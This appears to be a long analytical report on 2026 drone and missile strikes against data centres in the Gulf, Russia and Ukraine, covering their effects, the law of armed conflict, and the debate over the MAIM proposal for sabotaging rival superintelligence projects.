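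None of this shows that the military work was running in the Gulf. UNIDIR found no public information on whether these sites were supporting military operations, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they were. Amazon and Microsoft operate cloud regions exclusively for the Pentagon. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that sensitive government work stays inside the United States, although the strikes may have affected contractors' data and other non-operational material.

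Even if some military work was running in the data centres, the Pentagon could probably have moved it. Cloud firms market their services partly on how easily customers can move work between regions, and they would probably give priority to a military with a contract that large. The data centres were therefore poor targets for an attacker with a military aim. Kahn wrote in March that outsiders did not know whether the strikes had affected American military computing.

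RUSI suggests one other military purpose, which is to learn what a data centre does by hitting it and watching what stops working. This seems unlikely to work here, because outsiders could see a bank's app fail but would struggle to tell that an intelligence analyst had lost access to a model.

### Banks, investors and the Abu Dhabi campus

The strikes disrupted civilian services. Tom's Hardware found that Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported disruption, as did the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem. The disruption was mostly short because most of the data centres' customers moved to other regions.

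The damage to investment could be much larger. The Gulf states want to depend less on oil, so they have spent heavily to attract American technology firms, offering cheap energy and a reputation for safety. Kahn reports that President Trump's tour of the region in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges. The best-known project was a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be among the largest AI sites outside the United States.

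In September six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). It would probably build a network of data centres in several places instead of a single ten-square-mile campus. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and putting some facilities underground. The first phase, the $30 billion Stargate UAE, was expected to go ahead with some added protection, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating before the end of 2026.

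Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the work. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said construction was progressing as planned. Dispersal is usually expensive, as it was for German aircraft makers in 1943. A dispersed AI campus would need more guards, cooling plants and network links. It might also be less suitable for training large models, which developers still prefer to do mostly at one site.

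Signed leases are a better test of confidence in the campus than building plans. OpenAI was due to take a fifth of the capacity. Tom's Hardware, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that no one had signed a lease, well over a year after the campus was announced. The war can't explain all of that delay, because it began about nine months after the announcement. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" with the UAE.

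Evidence on insurance is thin. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, head of the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could destroy. He gave no premiums and named no insurer that had refused cover, and his company could benefit if data centres were built in America instead, since they would buy American power. He also overstates the damage one cheap drone can do to a site of that value. But insurers can raise their prices without expecting total destruction, and AWS's experience shows that a single strike can close a building for months.

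This makes an economic motive believable, but data centres were a small part of Iran's economic pressure. Iran was also attacking oil and gas sites, and RUSI describes the closure of the Strait of Hormuz as its main way of imposing economic costs. The strikes on AWS would have caused far smaller immediate losses than the closure. They would make more sense as an attack on the Gulf's plans for an economy that no longer relied on oil.

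### A threat to foreign technology firms

The coercive explanation fits the public evidence best. An attacker who wants to frighten companies and their hosts only needs a building with a famous American owner, where an outage would be noticed by millions of people. What a particular server is doing hardly matters. RUSI concludes that the attacks were mostly a message to everyone who supports American military power.

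Iran's later behaviour supports the same interpretation. It named many firms it had not attacked, included offices that could contribute little to any war effort, and publicly threatened an unfinished data centre that was not yet supporting anyone's operations. It has also threatened undersea cables. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Axios that the message was about how damaging direct conflict with Iran would be.

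Iranian newspapers have treated the UAE's change of plan as a victory. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents the change as a consequence of hosting American forces. The article is propaganda and overstates what Reuters reported, but it shows how Iran wants other governments to interpret the strikes.

Coercion succeeds only if the other side changes its decisions. So far the UAE has responded with plans for dispersal and air defence, and its American partners have not publicly abandoned the project. Amazon says it remains committed to customers in both countries. Iran may have made the Gulf a more expensive place to build data centres without getting anyone to stop working with the American military. The unsigned lease could be an early sign that this is changing, or an ordinary commercial delay.

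The three motives can coexist, as RUSI says. An Iranian commander might have hoped to disrupt American operations, expected to hurt the UAE's economy, and known that the pictures would frighten investors regardless.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict presumes that an object is civilian, and armed forces may not attack civilian objects. A building loses this protection if it becomes a military objective. To qualify, it must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

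Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer at Harvard, told The Intercept that whether a facility is a lawful target depends on what it is doing at the time of the attack. An enemy might lawfully attack a data centre that a developer is using to train or adjust a model for current military operations. A site that finished training the same model last year and now does something else would not be a lawful target on that ground.

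An attacker must therefore have good reason to believe, before it strikes, that a particular building is helping the enemy. A general belief that AWS works for the Pentagon isn't enough. The translation of Iran's stated reason matters here. Kahn quotes Fars as saying that Iran attacked the Bahrain site "to identify the role" of such centres in supporting the enemy. Taken literally, that would be close to admitting that Iran didn't know what their role was. The Intercept's version is that Iran wanted to highlight their role, which suggests that Iran believed it already knew. Either way, Iran has published no evidence about what these buildings were running.

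UNIDIR also says, more debatably and without giving an argument, that an attacker must assess the military advantage without regard to any backup arrangements for the site. This would prevent a military from gaining legal protection for its data centres merely by keeping backups. But if an army can move its work to another country in minutes, destroying the original building may bring no advantage, and it is hard to see how anyone could assess a "definite" advantage without considering that.

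Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined all of the relevant treaties, so some do not bind them. But many governments regard the basic test as customary law, which applies to every state.

### Shared buildings

Most cloud data centres could serve a hospital, a shop and an army at the same time. Lawyers call such objects dual-use. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute told The Intercept that, under the dominant view, if part of a building makes an effective contribution to military action, the whole building can become a military objective, even when most of its users are civilians.

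To be lawful, an attack must also be proportionate. RUSI says this means the military benefit must exceed the civilian harm. The treaty rule is somewhat looser, and forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. When a data centre is attacked, much of the harm happens elsewhere, such as when a hospital loses its records or a family can't pay for food. Lawyers have less experience of weighing outages than deaths and ruined buildings, and they disagree about whether data counts as an object that the law protects.

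Suppose an army rents one of a data centre's ten halls. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, two specialists in the law of war whom The Intercept quotes, argue that an attacker who could hit only the military servers would have to do so. AWS's experience suggests that such a strike would seldom spare the other halls, because firefighters may have to cut power to the whole building and water can spread beyond the military hall. An attacker who knows this should include the other nine halls in the expected harm.

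Finding out who uses a data centre may be impossible. Cloud firms don't publish lists of their customers or say where each customer's work runs, and that may change from day to day. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says even the providers may not know what a given site supports. This secrecy helps protect military customers from attack, but it also makes it harder for a careful enemy to avoid harming civilians. A careless enemy can also more easily claim that any cloud building is a military base.

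### The defender's duty to take precautions

A defending state also has a legal duty to take "all feasible precautions" to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks. UNIDIR asks whether this might require governments to keep military and civilian data centres physically apart, or to add protection to shared ones. It doesn't say who should pay or whether the duty falls on the state that hosts a data centre, the state whose army uses it, or the company that owns it. In the Gulf these could be three different parties. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks mixing military and civilian work could itself raise legal concerns if it makes an attack more likely or more harmful to civilians.

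According to Reuters, the UAE is already considering putting the data centres that hold its most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Civilians would be safer if the army's work were kept apart from theirs. But an enemy could more easily justify attacking a purely military site, since it would not have to weigh harm to civilians, such as bank customers, against the military advantage. The army would also lose access to the spare capacity of an ordinary cloud, so if its work can run only inside a mountain, it will need a second such site as a backup.

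## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on data centres, 2026

Half a year after Iran's first strikes in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centres in earnest. Russia struck many small Ukrainian providers, while Ukraine concentrated on Yandex, which runs much of Russia's web search, online payments, taxis, deliveries and cloud computing. Ukraine damaged three of Yandex's large sites in four days, but Yandex had prepared to lose only one.

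### The order of events

Russia damaged an important Kyiv data centre on 2 July and began sustained attacks on 23 September. About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems after that day's drone attack, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* that the provider Utels reconnected most of its customers within about two hours. By 24 September Russia had destroyed the data centre that housed the hosting company MiroHost. It damaged sites of Datagroup and Cosmonova on 25 September, then hit Cosmonova again the next day and put it out of operation. The television channel Novyny.Live and the military outlet Armiia TV suspended their output, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*.

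Ukraine replied on 8 October with a drone strike on Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, then struck Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Some accounts give other dates. T-invariant, a Russian-language science publication, dated the Kaluga strike a day before the Sasovo one, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. It probably reversed the two, because *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported the Sasovo shutdown on 8 October, and Yandex's statement about Kaluga appeared the next morning in Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). Sources also disagree about whether Yandex has five or six data centres. The company's website lists five, according to CNews' *Смещен с постов топ-менеджер, построивший дата-центры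 «Яндекса»* (2026).

On 14 October Ukraine struck a data centre in Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and on 18 October a drone hit one owned by VK, which runs the social network VKontakte. Neither strike seems to have had much immediate effect. *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Sberbank's site was still under construction. VK said its services were working normally.

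Kyiv describes its strikes as retaliation, according to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). If Ukraine hoped to make Russia stop, it has not succeeded so far. The Russian defence ministry said that Russian drones struck a data centre in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on the night of 2 December, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). The extent of the damage is unknown.

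### Why losing three sites was so much worse than losing one

On the day it lost Sasovo, Yandex said it had moved the affected work to its other sites. It warned that customers might be unable to create new cloud resources and advised them to move their own work elsewhere. NetBlocks, which monitors internet traffic, measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70% of normal. The next day, drones disabled several modules at Kaluga, which Yandex had once called its most powerful data centre, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). Vladimir shut down completely two days later. Customers who had followed the advice by moving to another Yandex site that then failed would have been in the same position as AWS customers in the UAE in March.

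A source familiar with Yandex's systems told The Bell, a Russian business publication, that the company can lose one data centre without critical consequences, but that losing two causes serious problems and losing three endangers its core services. Yandex had run drills for an accident at one site but was unprepared when it lost three, according to *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, an Associated Press (AP) report in The New Indian Express.

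The arithmetic is simple. If a company has n equal sites, each busy for a share u of its capacity, and loses k of them, then

share of work served = min(1, (n − k) / (n × u))

Suppose that five sites have 100 units of compute each and are 75% busy, so that the company has 375 units of work. (The numbers are invented.)

| Sites lost | Capacity left | Room for more work | Share of work served |
|---|---|---|---|
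| 0 | 500 | 125 spare | 100% |
| 1 | 400 | 25 spare | 100% |
| 2 | 300 | 75 short | 80% |
| 3 | 200 | 175 short | 53% |

Customers may not notice the first loss, but it uses up 100 of the 125 spare units. The company then could not safely lose another site, even though its services appear normal. Its best move is probably to switch off some unimportant work immediately, before it has to.

Valery Stromov, who runs Yandex's voice assistant business, told Forbes that requests fall about tenfold at night and that an automatic system then assigns idle servers to model training (CNews, *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях*, 2026). In an emergency, Yandex could presumably stop the training and keep those servers for users, which would protect its services but set back its next model.

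Stored data adds a second problem, because nobody can copy a file out of a building that has no power. Suppose a company keeps two copies of every file at two of its five sites, chosen at random. If it loses one site, every file is still accessible, but a tenth of the files become inaccessible if it loses two sites, and three-tenths if it loses three. Yandex's file storage service, Yandex Disk, kept copies at different sites and could deliver a file as long as one copy was accessible. Its engineers still needed several weeks to rebuild racks of drives and recover fragments of damaged files, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). By 30 November they had restored access to 99.99% of the data and had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost.

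### Which services failed

Yandex's payment, taxi, food delivery, music and smart-home services had failures, as did companies that rent its cloud. Customers of the Dodo pizza chain could not order online or buy in its restaurants. Shoppers had trouble with the online marketplace Wildberries and the supermarket chains Pyaterochka and Magnit. Arbitration courts reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions. The disruption also reached Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia. Yandex's voice assistant, Alisa, and several AI chatbots had lasting disruption, according to the AP.

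Yandex restored most key cloud services within days, the AP says, but Vedomosti reports that access to the company's key services returned only towards the end of October. The two reports may refer to different services. Engineers prioritised payments and transfers over credit products and transaction histories. Taxi drivers accepted orders by phone call and received addresses by text, which was slow but needed very little computing. Yandex also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which normally takes it months.

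Yandex restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and said in November that the remaining 2.84% could not be recovered. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, assuming that the percentage refers to all data in the cloud. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) takes it to refer only to data that the strikes affected, which would make the loss smaller. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data. The company now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines, although customers can still turn them off, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026).

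The Russian government has also begun to decide in advance who keeps service in a shortage, which cloud contracts may not specify. On 2 November President Putin signed a decree that requires commercial data centre operators to reserve 10% of their capacity. Vedomosti reports that the reserve is for a "white list" of online services that must stay available during internet shutdowns and attacks on data centres. However, destroying a data centre also destroys the capacity reserved there. In the invented example, 10% of five sites is 50 units, and only 20 of them survive the loss of three sites. The white list would have to fit into those 20 units, or the government would have to take more capacity from everyone else.

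### Yandex's supercomputers

Yandex trains AI models on three supercomputers. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov stood at Sasovo, and Galushkin stood at Vladimir. Yandex's *Supercomputers* says that all three are dedicated to machine learning and that Chervonenkis, the largest, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. About 22 of today's standard 72-chip Nvidia racks hold as many chips, and the newer chips are much faster. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in November 2021 and 101st in June 2026.

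The first reports suggested that Russia had lost all three machines. T-invariant gave the most detailed account, which UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarises. Yandex cooled its servers directly with outside air, and T-invariant reported that this drew soot from the fires into the racks, where it caused short circuits. Cleaning might take up to half a year, and replacing ruined A100s would take years. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Russian activist group Internet Protection Society, told the AP that it was hard to expect anything to have survived intact.

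Yandex contradicted these accounts on 26 October, saying that the attacks had not damaged the supercomputers and that it was already setting them up at new sites. It gave no date for restarting them. Only Yandex could inspect the machines, but it also had good reason to play down the damage, and it withdrew its annual revenue forecast a few days later. The statement is probably mostly true, since Yandex would find it awkward to announce a move and never finish it, but "not damaged" could include machines that needed thorough cleaning. T-invariant was right that the machines had stopped. If Yandex's account is accurate, the expensive equipment outlasted its building, as the machine tools did at Schweinfurt.

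Yandex's three machines may be easier to move than a modern training cluster. A source told Forbes that they work independently, so Yandex can put each one wherever it finds enough power and cooling. Even so, Yandex lost at least two weeks of training on each machine, and probably much more.

Sanctions would have made real damage much worse. An American company that lost 1,592 old A100s could order newer chips and wait its turn, but a Russian company would first have to find someone willing to sell to it. In UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, cyber policy researcher Oleg Shakirov says ordinary data centre equipment is also hard to replace, because Russia imports most of it and faces both sanctions and high world demand. Experts who spoke to the Russian newspaper Kommersant expected Yandex to need about six months to replace what it had lost,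 but Klimarev doubted that a year would be enough.

The size of the setback to Russian AI therefore depends heavily on whether the chips survived. UA.News' headline claim that the strikes set it back "by years" rests on damage that Yandex denies. The AP quotes Klimarev as saying that the strikes put Russia far behind in the AI race, but it was already far behind. Martin cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia trails the United States and China by as much as three to five years. He expects the strikes to have a minimal effect on the global race but to set Russia back further.

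The most likely direct result seems to be a delay of weeks or months in Yandex's training. The indirect delay may be longer, because the sites that Ukraine struck in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times, and Russian AI developers were already short of chips and electricity. While repairs continue, those developers have to compete with shops and banks for the remaining capacity. The unfinished Sberbank site, which the AP calls an AI hub, could matter more in two years than it did in October.

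### Why Ukraine's services recovered more easily

MiroHost lost the Ukrainian data centre that housed its equipment, but its founder said 90–95% of its customers noticed nothing because they used servers outside the country. Ukraine also keeps critical data in allied European states, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* says much of the country's digital infrastructure runs on AWS. Russia would have to attack a NATO member to strike copies in Poland or Germany.

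Foreign clouds could not replace local networks, which a household in Kyiv needs to reach a server in Frankfurt. Russia's September strikes did much of their damage to local networks and exchange points, so Ukrainian providers needed duplicate equipment inside the country. Datagroup had it, and after the strike on its Kyiv site it told customers that all its services were running from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents a Ukrainian internet exchange, said many providers cannot afford duplicate equipment.

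Russian policy requires companies to store data inside the country, so Yandex's customers had fewer alternatives. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told the AP that this made Russian infrastructure relatively easy to take down. Another reason, he said, is that Yandex combines the functions of several large American companies and keeps them "concentrated in just a few data centers". Russia could spread its data across many more sites while still keeping it all in the country. Yandex has started to do this by distributing its cloud among new independent locations in several Russian regions, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Російський "Яндекс" безповоротно втратив дані 3% клієнтів після атак дронів*.

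Some customers are looking abroad anyway. A manager at the cloud company ITGlobal.com told Kommersant that interest in data centres in Kazakhstan had risen, and two other industry sources said some firms, which they did not name, had begun to move. Klimarev expects the authorities to relax some of their internet controls as a result, although the policy was meant to achieve independence from foreigners.

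Two other differences confound the comparison between foreign and domestic clouds. Russia spread its attacks over at least eight Ukrainian companies, while Ukraine knocked out much of a single very large one. Ukraine has also had more than four years to prepare, while its power grid and networks were under attack.

### Did the strikes hurt either army?

Politico reported that Ukraine meant the Yandex strikes to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. Benson describes them as part of a campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on. The known effects fit Benson's description better, because the reported outages affected shops, banks, courts and news sites. Some military work may also have stopped without being reported, since neither army would advertise such a loss, but the public evidence for it is weak.

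There was some early doubt about whether Ukraine had aimed at Yandex. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* noted that the Sasovo site occupies former premises of a machine-tool factory with customers in the defence industry. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir made it very unlikely that Ukraine had hit Yandex by accident.

Russia's claims are just as hard to check. Its defence ministry said that New-Telco, one of the Kyiv sites Russia struck on 23 September, handled internet traffic for Ukraine's defence ministry, and that the Dnipro site helped the army process satellite images. The Kyiv Independent could not verify the claims about the Kyiv sites. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that these were civilian facilities and that people depend on them for missile warnings. An internet exchange could carry both military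 and civilian traffic, so both governments may be telling part of the truth. Joseph Jarnacki of RUSI told Politico that strikes like those on Yandex probably violate the law of armed conflict.

The larger military effect of Ukraine's strikes may be to divert Russia's air defences, which Reiners says are too few for such a big country. If Russia moves missiles and guns to protect data centres, it will have fewer for refineries and the front. Ukraine would then gain an advantage similar to the one the Allies gained when Germany pulled weapons back to defend its cities.

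### The dispute over Russian bots

President Zelensky said the strikes on Yandex had reduced the activity of pro-Russian bots. Users of the social network X reported the same, and many shared a Cloudflare chart of falling bot traffic. Cloudflare is an American company that handles traffic for many websites.

Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026) rejected that interpretation of its chart. On 11 October, traffic fell 99% below normal on Yandex's search network and 90% below normal on its cloud network, according to 24 Chasa's *След ударите по „Яндекс“ руските ботове не спрели работа*. But "bot" in Cloudflare's data means any automated program, and almost all the traffic that disappeared from the search network came from Yandex's own software reading web pages for its search engine.

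The two networks' shares of Russian bot requests are also too small to support the claim. Before the strikes, the search network produced about 7% of these requests and the cloud network about 2%. Cloudflare had verified 93.6% of the search network's bots as legitimate. Possibly malicious requests therefore made up about 2.5% of the Russian total, with less than half a percentage point from search and two points from the cloud, so few social media users would have noticed even if all of them had stopped permanently.

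Many of the bots kept running. One gambling company that uses Cloudflare saw malicious requests from Yandex's cloud drop to zero, but the same activity appeared from other Russian hosts. Over a week, Russian bot requests aimed at gambling accounts rose from 167.7 million to 170.1 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches*. On one social platform, Russian bot requests to post, reply or like fell by 5.7%, which might be ordinary variation. The bots' operators probably had little data to move, so they could rent servers elsewhere within hours, while a shop with its database on Yandex had to wait for Yandex to recover it.

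Cloudflare can see only the traffic that passes through its own services, so Russian influence operations may have declined elsewhere. Olga Belogolova of Johns Hopkins University, who used to oversee policy on influence operations at Meta, thinks this is unlikely because the people who run such operations do not usually host them on Yandex (UA.News, *Cloudflare found no evidence that Russian influence operations stopped*).

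## Stopping a rival's AI project: the MAIM proposal

Ukraine's strikes on Yandex stopped three supercomputers that trained AI models, although Ukraine seems to have been targeting the company's business as a whole. Eighteen months earlier, in March 2025, three Americans had predicted attacks with a narrower purpose, in which great powers would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

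The MAIM proposal concerns superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that nobody could counter, perhaps including a defence against nuclear missiles. If that state lost control of its AI, other countries would be in danger too. Either way, its rivals would have good reason to stop the project before it finished. Governments would foresee this and hold back from such projects, so the threat of attack might be enough to prevent most attacks.

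The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could always strike back. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja explain that MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before a rival finishes its project, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. The saboteur therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike or reveal its identity.

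### From espionage to missiles

The MAIM proposal describes a ladder of increasingly severe measures, which lets a government show alarm without going straight to war. The lowest rung is espionage, which tells a state what its rival is building. Next is covert sabotage of training runs, which the developer might at first mistake for ordinary faults. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the same assets. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) extends the ladder to killing researchers and using nuclear weapons, but argues that China would be far less likely to take the extreme steps than the mild ones. Stealing the model's weights might also help, since a state with its own copy would be less far behind its rival.

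None of these measures, short of nuclear war, would end a large AI programme for good, because the staff and their knowledge would mostly survive and the owners could rebuild. The raids on Schweinfurt failed because of this kind of recovery, but in a race a delay can be enough. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States in AI between 2022 and 2025. An attack that delayed the leading American developers by six months would have closed that gap. Delaney also uses a six-month delay as his test of whether sabotage has worked.

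A delay is less useful to a state that can't use the time to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja expect countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, to be tempted by preventive war if they lose hope of sabotaging or stealing the best models. Such a state also has little AI of its own to sabotage in return, so the "mutual" part of the proposal hardly applies to it. It would have to keep attacking, as the Allies did at Leuna, or use the pause to get an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for an agreement, with MAIM holding off a dangerous project for some years until states can check on each other by less violent means.

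### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no equivalent of a nuclear launch, which is a single, unmistakable event. A country can add a few chips at a time and train slightly larger models, so no single step seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line that, if crossed, would lead a rival to respond with sabotage. They think disruption is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation of AI without human researchers. They call this an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people. They chose it as the red line because it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

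They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Delaney similarly argues that Russia flies its aircraft more cautiously near NATO countries than it otherwise would, even though it doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down.

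The proposed red line is less clear than it looks, because a laboratory can automate its research gradually. If AI systems do 95% of the work and people approve the results, one government might call that assistance and another might call it recursion. Delaney thinks even this red line is "quite fuzzy and continuous". A vague line can probably still deter a cautious government.

David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if the proposed one proved too late. An earlier line would give more warning, but it would also cover more projects that would never have become dangerous.

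### What a rival can see

A red line is useful only if other states can tell when someone has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Satellites and trade records reveal chips and data centres, but not a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model built for much less than its American competitors spent. Arnold adds that breakthroughs may come too fast for spies to report, and that research is spread across many laboratories. Spying could also provoke the other side, because an agent who monitors a project can steal its secrets.

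He worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. He also worries that it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

The first mistake could be common, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, only one of which is a bid for superintelligence. Foreign spies flag a dangerous project 90% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10% of the time. On average, they will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two in three alarms will be false. Better spying would reduce false alarms, and so would having fewer harmless projects that look dangerous.

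Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of the race itself. Frightened governments would spy and miscalculate even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and the proposal at least recommends talks, inspections and ways to verify where chips are. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that a government could act safely on the intelligence it has now. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf give reason to doubt it, since RUSI thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the centres were doing military work.

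### The risk of a wider war

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a critique for the think tank RAND, appeared within days of the original proposal. Mazarr restates its case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also fears that each would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

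Wildeford and Delaney agree that the threat may not be believable. American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be a more serious provocation. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance, which may never come, than nuclear war this year.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is itself an act of aggression, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this view as they understand the technology better. They also argue that small early measures would give both sides a chance to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. This is plausible if both sides interpret the measures the same way. But a state might intend a cyberattack on a data centre as a mild warning, while the victim might see it as preparation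 for an invasion of Taiwan.

Wildeford and Delaney objected that the world treated missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. That objection is weaker now, because Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres with drones or missiles in 2026. Ukraine did so deep inside nuclear-armed Russia without setting off a nuclear war. But all three were already fighting, so their attacks provide little evidence of how the United States would respond if China bombed a data centre in peacetime.

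Mazarr also rejects the view of the AI race that makes such attacks seem necessary. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and thinks it may take years to turn into military or economic power. If he is right, countries would face no single moment when they had to strike or submit. Hendrycks and Khoja don't share his confidence because they think automated research could speed everything up once it begins.

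Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The result is sensitive to his guesses and would fall to 11% if each 60% were 40%. It is also only a forecast and doesn't show whether the outcome would be desirable.

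### When sabotage deters

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a further objection from Rehman and colleagues. If the worst a saboteur can do is destroy a project the government would otherwise have to give up, a determined government may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

Let V be what the government would gain by winning the race, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and c the extra cost of trying, including any punishment. Carrying on is better than stopping when

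(1 − p) × V > c

If V is 100 and c is 10, the threat deters only if sabotage has more than a 90% chance of success. If c rises to 40, 60% is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply amounts to saying that c would be high. The government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it would face escalating measures from its rivals. (It might also lose control of its AI, which would lower V.)

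The saboteur makes a similar calculation, because it makes little sense to risk war for an attack that will probably fail, and much of the argument therefore depends on whether sabotage works. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would, because advanced AI needs billions of dollars of equipment in huge, hot buildings that are hard to put underground. They also point to lax security at most laboratories and fragile supplies of the best chips. Wildeford and Delaney reply that a developer could move its training elsewhere or spread it over many places. Which of them is right depends partly on engineering, which has changed quickly since 2025.

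### Why chips in one run must exchange data

Developers train a model on one large batch of examples at a time, adjusting its weights after each batch to improve its answers. To go faster, they give each of many groups of chips a copy of the model and a share of the batch. All the groups must then average the adjustments they calculate before any can continue.

Suppose four sites propose changes of +3, +1, −1 and +1 to the same weight. Every site applies the average, +1. If each site applied its own change instead, the company would have four slightly different models after one step and very different ones after a million.

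Waiting for the average makes the whole run depend on its slowest part. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, calculates the average time between interruptions in a run by dividing the average time for one chip by the number of chips. If each chip has one interruption a year, a run on 150,000 chips will have one about every three and a half minutes. In a conventional run, each interruption can stop all the other chips.

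Checkpoints limit how much work the developer has to repeat after an attack, but only if a copy exists outside the damaged building.

### Linking distant data centres

The conventional method can work over long distances if the cables are good enough. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would have about five seconds to process each batch and a quarter of a second to exchange results. Light would cross the 4,800 kilometres of fibre in about 24 milliseconds, so distance would not be a serious problem.

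The volume of data would be a problem, because the hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights and sending an adjustment for each of them in time would take about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings. In the worst case, a training run that would take 100 days at one site would take 105 days across several sites.

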